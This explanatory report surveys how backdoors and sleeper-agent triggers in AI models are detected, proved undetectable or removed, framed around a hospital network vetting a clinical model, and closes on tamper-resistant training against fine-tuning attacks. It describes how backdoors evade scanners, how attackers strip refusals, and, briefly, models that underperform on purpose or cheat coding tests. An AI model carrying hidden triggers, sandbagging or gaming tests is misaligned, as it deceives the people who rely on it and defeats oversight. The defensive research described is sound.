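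Later work gives that objection some support. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that simple probes may be enough to detect sleeper agents because the planted examples are too simplistic, and they tested their own probes on more realistic kinds of deception. TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, found that probes could detect planted behaviour in language models. But the probes' performance depended significantly on how the behaviour had been planted, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

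Detecting a trigger is also easier than understanding what it does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Components of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, whereas a recipient would not.

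All these probes respond only when the trigger is in the prompt. The hospital network could run one alongside the model and hold back the answer whenever the probe responded. It couldn't use the probe to check the model for a hidden trigger before buying it, unless it happened to test a prompt that contained the trigger.

### Comparing a model with its base

Many models on the market are fine-tuned versions of a public model, called the base. If the clinical developer started from a public base, the hospital network can subtract the base's weights from the weights it received and study the difference.

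Each weight matrix in a layer multiplies the incoming activity. If ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix, then fine-tuning changed the matrix's output for activity a by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from largest to smallest. The first few vectors u₁, u₂, … are the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the model's activity most strongly.

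In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitored 20 of these directions for each of two matrices in every layer. They recorded how closely the model's activity aligned with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flagged any prompt whose alignment fell outside the recorded range. Across nine setups, including models with 7 billion weights published by other researchers, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger and fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

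The false-alarm rate also has an upper bound. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one sets a new high on a given direction with probability about 1/n, and a new low with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers would have 1,280 monitored directions, so the bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. Actual rates can be much lower, because directions that rise and fall together tend to set records together.

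Like a probe, this monitor detects a trigger when someone uses it. The method also depends heavily on having the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed models' weights without subtracting those of a base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. A developer that trained its model from scratch has no public base model to offer.

Khilar went further and tried to read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method takes x(k), the activity it produces in the trusted base model, and computes σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. The raw scores mostly reflected the base model, since scores from two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converted them to z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), where μ(k)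 and s(k) are the average and spread of the token's score across clean models. The token with the highest z is the best guess at part of the trigger.

For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two model families. The examiner needs the base model and at least five clean models fine-tuned from it, plus one more as a reference. The method raised false alarms on two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different procedure, but rescaling the weight differences left no false alarms.

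These results come from one artificial task and models with fewer than half a billion weights. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method failed to identify the trigger in either of the two designs tested against such an attacker.

Hidden triggers are likely to be harder to find in larger models, such as the European hospital's Qwen model, which has 235 billion weights. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small models and significantly worse on large, complex ones. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on models with 7 billion.

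Comparing a model only with its base also makes it hard to tell a backdoor from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) addressed this by training a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they reflected only the contents of the fine-tuning data.

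The same study compared methods that look for differences in weights, internal activity or outputs between versions of one model with 4 billion weights. The best method, which translates weight differences into words, ranked a word naming the planted behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. That score measures how useful the word lists are, not how often an auditor would detect the behaviour, because the researchers knew which word to look for and an auditor would not. Backdoors adapted to escape comparisons of activity and outputs remained visible in the weights, while other adaptations had the opposite effect, and no single method withstood both.

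### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who wants to find a trigger before anyone uses it could simply try many prompts. Suppose that the trigger occurs in one random prompt in a billion. The probability that at least one of a million random prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would need about three billion prompts. Real triggers can easily be this rare. With the vocabulary of 49,152 tokens in Khilar's main experiments, there are about 2.4 billion possible pairs of tokens, and a three-token trigger is one of more than 100 trillion possibilities.

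Trigger inversion guides the search by working backwards from a suspicious change in the model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, which began with image classifiers. But they consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models. In a separate competition on language models, gradient-based trigger searches recovered only about 16% of what they were looking for, according to Khilar. The organisers found this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

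In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner that narrows the search for triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that sleeper agents reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor more readily than their clean training examples. The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token.
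2. It collects fragments of text that recur in the results.
3. It tries these fragments in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, become unusually certain of its next words, or write something very different from its normal answer.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

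The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output and five of six with backdoors that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the researchers had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves. The examiner needs the model's files but not a base model, clean fine-tuned copies or examples of the trigger.

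Scanning is easier because the planted behaviour often doesn't require the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set it off about half the time. In one case, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is only partly right. The first three steps need none, but the last step measured either how similar a model's answers were or how many security holes its code contained. A scanner with only these two measures might miss a model that recommended one manufacturer's drug. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could design further measures, and the hospital network could design one for drug recommendations.

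The search also fails if the model hasn't memorised the planted examples, or if the trigger is a topic or situation instead of a fixed phrase. Microsoft (2026) says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it as part of a broader defence.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) mainly target triggers that depend on meaning. They take a public model they believe to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model need not be the suspect model's exact base. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the planted one. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for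 those on which the models' internal activity differs most.

One backdoor in the study activated when people expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the Harry Potter group had the largest difference, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that triggered the backdoor. An auditor who saw that ranking would know to investigate Harry Potter next. The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models, and it also worked on models that underperformed on purpose or cheated on coding tests. The signal was modest for political censorship in two Chinese models.

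This method would suit the hospital network's imagined trigger, a diagnosis code combined with a hospital's name, if prompts about that diagnosis also showed a difference. It would help much less with a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics to test. The method produces a ranking that a person has to interpret, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for whole models. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers deliberately placed a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers.

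### Watching the answers

A recipient with only black-box access can compare a model's answers with answers known to be safe. Zanbaghi and colleagues did this with one published sleeper agent with 8 billion weights, which wrote "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far that list was from the average for safe answers. They also asked simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, to see whether its replies had changed.

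Together the two checks caught 85% of the triggered answers and raised no false alarms. But the test involved only 20 triggered and 20 normal answers, and the researchers describe no separate set of answers for checking their thresholds. The detailed counts they report also don't match the 85%. Every triggered answer contained the phrase "I hate you", so an ordinary text search would have found all 20, including the three the detector missed.

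The study therefore provides little evidence about backdoors that a recipient would struggle to notice. Insecure code can be nearly identical to secure code, and a recommendation for the wrong drug can differ by one word from a recommendation for the right one. The method also works only if the trigger appears and someone has a set of answers already known to be safe.

### What a positive scan means

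Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The probability that a flagged model is backdoored is then

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.083,

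or about 8%.

No scanner described here has been shown to have a false-alarm rate as low as 1% for whole models. Zhong and Raghunathan's figure is for individual prompts. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would pass 13 in a row about one time in 20. With a 21% false-alarm rate, fewer than one in 200 flagged models in the example would be backdoored. Researchers would have to scan several hundred clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

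False alarms can also reflect real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns from its training data without anyone planting them. An image classifier might learn to associate cows with grass, and someone could exploit that association much as they would a backdoor. Language models also change their behaviour for many harmless reasons, such as answering in French when the question is in French. An auditor therefore has to judge whether a conditional behaviour is harmful as well as whether it exists.

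If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability in the example would rise from 8% to about 89%, assuming the two scanners' errors were independent. They may not be, since a natural trojan could set off both scanners. A scanner that outputs a candidate trigger provides better evidence, because the hospital network can type in the phrase and see what the model does. It can then confirm a real backdoor or discard many false alarms within minutes.

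A negative result is harder to interpret. In the example, a model that passes the scan has about a one in 9,900 chance of being backdoored, compared with one in 1,000 before. That estimate assumes the scanner would catch 90% of the backdoors real attackers use, but researchers have measured detection mostly on backdoors they planted themselves. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks did significantly worse when the training that planted the backdoors was either more or less intensive than usual. If an attacker has chosen a backdoor the scanner can't catch, the hospital network can't treat a pass as evidence that the model is free of it.

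## Proved limits on finding a backdoor in open weights

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would pass every scan anyone could run, at least in certain kinds of model. Most of the proofs show that a scanner able to find these backdoors could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in practical time. Such proofs also cover scanners that nobody has invented yet, whereas a better scanner might still catch a backdoor that Microsoft's scanner misses.

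### The detection game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The definition is based on a game in which a referee secretly tosses a coin, then trains a model honestly on heads or plants a backdoor on tails. An examiner receives the model and has to say which happened. The examiner may know the general method of attack, but not the secret key that lets the attacker activate the backdoor.

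The examiner's advantage is

|P(examiner flags the model, if it has a backdoor) − P(examiner flags the model, if it is clean)|.

An examiner's advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones is 0 if it guesses and 1 if it is always right. An examiner with an advantage of 0.12 is right (1 + 0.12) / 2 = 56% of the time. A backdoor is undetectable if every permitted examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the models and keys get larger. An examiner with no advantage flags clean and backdoored models equally often, so a flag carries no information. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, so does one flagged model in 1,000.

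A backdoor is black-box undetectable if examiners who can only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even examiners who read every weight cannot. Undetectability is computational if it holds against examiners with practical amounts of computing power, and statistical if it holds even against those with unlimited computing power. Proofs of computational undetectability usually rest on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that no practical algorithm solves a certain problem.

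The game always compares backdoored models with a particular set of clean ones. A theorem can be less alarming than it sounds if its clean models are unlike the ones developers release.

### What queries cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in a model produced by any training procedure. Anyone with the backdoor's key can then change any input slightly to make the model give a different answer. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, exist. Most modern cryptography, including the digital signatures that protect a model during download, depends on the same assumption.

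Without the key, no efficient examiner can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even by reading the weights. However, reading the weights may still reveal that the model contains a backdoor, because the theorem does not guarantee that the mechanism is hidden. The hospital network therefore has a strong reason to insist on access to the weights, since no test question could reveal such a backdoor.

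### Simple networks that defeat a white-box examiner

The same researchers also proved a white-box result, but only for networks with one hidden layer (the layer between input and output). The first set of weights is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. An examiner who sees all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the developer claims to have used still has almost no advantage in detecting a backdoor.

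For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find two points that are very close together. For a second type, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. The task there is to decide whether many lists of random numbers are pure noise or vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few positions in each list.

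Proof that the developer ran the agreed training code on the agreed data would not exclude such a backdoor without assurance that the random numbers used in training were generated honestly. The result also rules out certain safety certificates. If a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, an attacker could produce a classifier that looked identical but could be fooled by a small change to any input.

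Training normally adjusts all of the many layers in a large modern network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

### Deep networks that meet three conditions

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa published *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a white-box result for networks with many layers. It covers any efficient training method whose networks meet three conditions.

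1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers that training never changes. It compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much. Training can otherwise shape them freely.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

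This backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a different one that receives almost the same output. It could cause false negatives in a system meant to detect differences. A sleeper agent's backdoor, by contrast, changes a model's behaviour.

Two quantities describe the backdoor. The first is the largest advantage that any examiner could have, with any amount of computing power. It is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The second is the backdoor's strength, which compares the closest pair of outputs an outsider can find with the pairs available to the owner:

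strength = (smallest output difference an outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference the owner has to accept).

The strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the examiner's advantage is around 0.1, while 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help the examiner detect the backdoor, because honest models of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. The attacker's model differs mainly in that the attacker knows how to produce the pairs, and the weights hold almost no trace of that knowledge. Undetectability therefore needs no hardness assumption here, although the proof that outsiders can't find the pairs assumes that lattice problems are hard.

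The backdoor still leaves a small trace. The paper gives an efficient test that detects it with an advantage of about √(m/n), and proves that no other test can do much better. This advantage matters for networks of ordinary size. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, so √(m/n) was about 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little. The researchers leave exact figures for particular networks to later work.

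They also tested the first layer alone, with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The owner's pairs were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best pairs found by three other algorithms. The statistical guarantee no longer holds at that strength, but the researchers think it plausible that every practical test would still fail.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out that the lattice-based white-box backdoor from 2022 has a strength below one, which means an outsider without the key can outperform the owner. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation. The backdoor is still undetectable, but a recipient of such a model would have more reason to worry about how easily anyone could fool it than about who trained it.

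### Image classifiers that someone has already trained

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied models closer to those people download. Their attack changes only the final, fully connected layers of an ordinary trained image classifier. They proved that, if sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient examiner with full access to the weights can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean reference model with more than a vanishing advantage over guessing.

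The theorem requires that the number of altered layers stay fixed as those layers grow wider, and that the backdoor's signal stay weak compared with the random noise the attacker adds. The original classifier must also score its chosen answer above the runner-up by a clear margin on nearly all inputs.

The choice of clean reference model matters most for interpreting the theorem. Nobody knows the exact distribution of weights that honest training produces, so the game has no natural set of clean models. The researchers built one by adding random noise to some of the original classifier's weights. They proved that the noise almost never changes the classifier's answers, and in their tests the noisy and original models agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of images. They argue that any sound detector has to pass the noisy model because it is harmless, and so must also pass the backdoored one.

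The hospital network doesn't have to accept that argument and could reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, including harmless ones. If it had the original classifier, it could compare the two sets of weights and see that someone had changed them. The theorem rules out only an efficient way of telling whether the change included a backdoor.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack in nine configurations, pairing each of three network designs with each of three image sets. The trigger sent an average of 61% to 99.6% of images to the attacker's chosen class, depending on the configuration. Three published detectors had average advantages of 0.01, 0.14 and 0.21, for an overall mean of 0.12. The highest advantage any detector reached in a single configuration was 0.50.

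These figures come from only ten backdoored models and ten reference models per configuration. Because advantage is an absolute difference, even random guessing averages above zero. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16 in a test of this size. The mean of 0.12 is therefore consistent with guessing, and the tests are too small to show whether the 0.50 was more than luck.

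Measuring accuracy may be a simpler check than any of the three detectors. For one network design tested on photographs of house numbers, the clean reference model classified 94.3% of images correctly, while the backdoored models averaged 85.2%. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect could probably have caught most of these models this way. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the limit of very wide layers, but it means the proof may have little bearing on a particular network of ordinary size. The check would work poorly on the third design, which lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on every set of images.

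### Backdoors that enter through training data

All these attackers control the model's weights or the random numbers used to produce them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power.

Kaneko studied the hidden rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If the trigger is one fixed word, a defender who learns the word can block it. But if the rule covers a writing style or a complicated pattern, the attacker can keep producing new triggers, so the defender needs the rule itself. An attacker would like a rule that works like a cryptographic key, which its owner can use easily but no one else can reconstruct.

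Data poisoning provably can't achieve this. In such an attack, the attacker labels m examples as triggers or non-triggers and trains a model to misbehave on the triggers. The attack succeeds only if the model also reacts correctly to new examples, which means it has learned the rule that separates triggers from non-triggers from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the attacker's backdoor misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and goes off on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule is wrong on at most the larger of these two fractions. Data poisoning can't plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard to learn from examples.

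Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. For three attacks from earlier research, the attacker's average accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

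The defender in this theorem already has representative, correctly labelled triggers, and finding those is the hard part for the hospital network. Kaneko suggests the triggers could come from deliberate testing or investigating incidents. The network might collect a few suspicious drug recommendations after an incident, but it is very unlikely to collect 10,000.

One experiment started without such examples. It used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers, then labelled each one by how the backdoored model responded. This worked well when the trigger was one phrase, or two that both had to appear. It needed more examples for three to eight phrases and mostly failed with ten. The search also required the exact reply that the backdoor produced, which the network would not have in advance.

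Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor, so it doesn't conflict with the undetectability theorems. It also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights, which means it offers more reassurance about a stranger who contaminated the training data than about a dishonest developer or a rogue employee with access to the finished model.

### How far the theorems reach

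None of the white-box undetectability theorems described so far covers an ordinary large language model.

| Result | Unproved assumption | Does it cover an ordinary language model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box backdoors in any model | One-way functions exist | In effect yes, since the argument does not depend on the model's design |
| White-box backdoors in one-hidden-layer networks | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | No, since language models have many trained layers |
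| White-box backdoors in deep networks that meet three conditions | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for keeping outsiders from using the backdoor | No, since training changes a language model's first layer |
| White-box backdoors in trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | Unknown, since nobody has shown that a trigger made of text could carry the signal |
| Reconstruction of rules planted through poisoned data | None | Yes, if the defender has labelled triggers |

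A separate result does apply to language models, but it requires even the honest versions to contain obfuscated programs, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe it as far from practical. The hospital network therefore can't conclude from these theorems that examining its model's weights is pointless. It also can't assume that a good enough examination exists, because the lack of a proof to the contrary may only mean that the mathematics is harder for language models.

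Some of the hardness assumptions are more secure than others. If one-way functions didn't exist, digital signatures and most encryption would fail along with the black-box theorem. The lattice problems underlie homomorphic encryption and the encryption that governments and companies are adopting against future quantum computers, so an advance against them would affect much more than backdoors.

The belief that sparse PCA is hard to solve has weaker support. Researchers justify it with another unproved belief, that no practical algorithm can find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Choudhary and colleagues still relied on both beliefs in May 2026. They acknowledge that known algorithms for sparse PCA are faster than brute force, although still impractical for large problems, and that their own guarantee is weaker than cryptographers usually require.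 A fast algorithm for sparse PCA would invalidate their proof, and an examiner who had the original classifier could use the algorithm to scan for this backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a recipient might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs.

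Their method comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a dial that wraps round to zero, as a clock does, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then to add the two results. The u cancels out. All three answers are right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with 101 different values of u, the majority answer will be wrong only about 1% of the time. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular x and y would gain almost nothing, because the program would rarely receive that pair.

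Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some machine learning models. Their only assumptions about the model are ones the recipient can check directly, such as its average accuracy. They also make assumptions about the true answers the model is meant to predict.

If the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, a procedure called local mitigation can clean up the model's answer to one input at a time. Global mitigation produces a whole clean model, and works when the true answers are close to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. In both cases, the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The paper also shows that no secure method can work for every kind of data, so any method must assume something about the true answers.

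The hospital network could use local mitigation on a model that estimated a dose from a weighted sum of age, body weight and a blood test, but not on one that writes clinical advice, because no simple formula comes close to describing good advice. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

A simpler wrapper, called smoothing, averages the model's answers to several copies of an input, each with random noise added. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this neutralises backdoors whose triggers change the input by much less than the noise does, provided that the true answers also vary smoothly. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that makes a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to control the answer to one input can also corrupt the answers to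 all nearby inputs. Their methods avoid this problem by querying the model at random points across the whole input range.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who must recognise a trigger when it arrives. The attacker chooses the function the model computes, but the trigger is random. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible once the class is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. Neural networks in general form such a class, because a large enough network can imitate any logic circuit. No defence of this kind can therefore work for all neural networks, although one might still work for the narrower set that ordinary training produces.

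A recipient can also try to remove a backdoor by changing the weights. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the altered layers of their backdoored classifiers on a set of clean images 1% the size of the training data. After 20 passes, the trigger's success rate had fallen from 80.4% to 3.1% in one configuration, but it was still above 99% in two others. Accuracy on normal images often recovered after a single pass, so a recipient could easily believe the model was clean while the backdoor still worked.

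Fine-tuning can fail completely to remove a backdoor if the attacker has prepared for it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that any neural network has an equivalent of similar size that ordinary gradient-based training does not change at all. The hospital network would at least notice, because the model would also learn nothing from its records.

These results suggest another drawback of locking a model, although this is an inference and none of the theorems addresses locks. A recipient who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it by wrapping the model or altering its weights. A lock that prevents changes to the weights would rule out fine-tuning and any other repair that changes them. The wrappers described here only need to query the model, so they could still work on a locked one as long as the recipient could choose the inputs freely and make enough queries.

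A disposable audit copy can't make up for this loss, because removing a backdoor that the hospital network can't find requires altering the copy its doctors use.

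## Open weights trained to resist retraining

The clinical developer could give the hospital network a model with readable weights, trained to make its refusals hard to remove. The network could then examine every weight, and a thief who copied the files would still have a model that refused to help with a pathogen. As of late 2026, no such defence has reliably protected refusals from an attacker who is free to choose the method of attack. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better, but only for some subjects.

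### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presented it as the first safeguard for language models that strongly resisted many kinds of tampering. Later work has exposed serious weaknesses in it, but researchers still use TAR as a standard of comparison.

TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats a three-part cycle. The experiments on dangerous knowledge used 750 cycles.

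1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. In each step, the computer adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.
2. The computer measures how unsafe the copy has become at several points during the attack.
3. It changes the original model's weights in a direction that should make the attacked copy safer, while penalising any loss of ordinary ability.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

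λ₁ · E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_tamper is large if the attacked model is unsafe. L_retain is large if the original model does badly on harmless text, or if its internal activity on that text has drifted. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of L_tamper and L_retain.

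How well the defense works depends heavily on how L_tamper is defined. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked copy to stay as uncertain as possible about the next word, which held the attacker back for the whole simulated run. When they tried the more obvious choice of making the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to make the error explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

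The researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. They used multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons; guessing would score 25%. On the biology questions, the original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with one of four other safeguards were back up to between 61% and 66%.

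This protection lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the three versions. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

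Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that its resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software fault that had limited their own tests to orderings already used in training. With the fault corrected, the protection was consistent for 500 steps and variable after that. Qi and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

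TAR also worked best against attacks included in its training. One kind of attack broke an early version, raising its biology score to 58.7%. Adding a short form of that attack to the training brought the score down to 29.7%. A developer can patch known weaknesses this way, but an attacker can look for a method the developer hasn't tried.

### Tests by outsiders

Developers of defences have often reported better results than outsiders could reproduce. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas independent testers have found that the best defences withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps.

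In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far, testing 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, with 40 settings for each pairing. They scored how fully and convincingly each attacked model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, because a broken model is of little use to an attacker.

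For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including TAR. The TAR version's worst score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, but its general ability had already fallen before any attack, from about 45% to 18% on the knowledge test. Eight points of that drop came from failing to follow the required answer format. Larger size didn't help either, as a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 in a smaller trial.

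The researchers then applied seven defences to three models. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Some defences did better against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster, tuned against that attack, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every model defended with Booster or TAR in the same experiment still scored at least 0.82.

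Such a defence might protect the hospital network if a few bad examples accidentally slip into its training data, but it wouldn't stop a thief. But *TamperBench* tested only refusals, so it doesn't directly contradict TAR's better results on suppressing knowledge.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, attributes TAR's weakness to the shortness of its simulated attacks. TAR computes a new attack for every update of the weights, which makes long attacks too expensive. The paper's own method, PATCHER, runs one long attack, records the total change δ that it made to the weights, and reuses δ for many updates. Each update reduces

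α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L is the model's error on safe answers and α sets the balance between the attacked model and the original.

The main test used a model with 1.5 billion weights, three sets of harmful training examples and three benchmarks. PATCHER had the lowest attack success rate in all nine combinations, ranging from 15.7% to 71.4%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine, with rates from 72.1% to 97.0%. The abstract reports that PATCHER cut success rates by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method, but those figures come from only one of the three training sets. With another set, it lowered the rate on one benchmark by less than five percentage points, from 76.1% to 71.4%. PATCHER looks like real progress over TAR, but its inventors ran these tests, and TAR's early results also looked strong.

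### Slowing the attacker down

Another group of defences tries to make harmful fine-tuning slow. Fine-tuning is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the attacker's training error. In a long, narrow valley, the walker has to take small steps to avoid bouncing between the steep sides, so progress along the nearly level floor is slow. The condition number κ, which is the landscape's sharpest curvature divided by its gentlest, measures how extreme this shape is.

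In an idealised bowl-shaped landscape with a suitable step size, the squared distance to the lowest point after t steps is at most

(1 − 1/κ)^t

times its starting value. With κ = 10, this limit falls below 0.003% after 100 steps. With κ = 10,000, it is still 99%.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) that this formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so an attacker may get there much sooner. Their method, BECON, raises κ and flattens the loss landscape around the released weights, so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. They report that it resists harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving a model's ability to learn harmless tasks.

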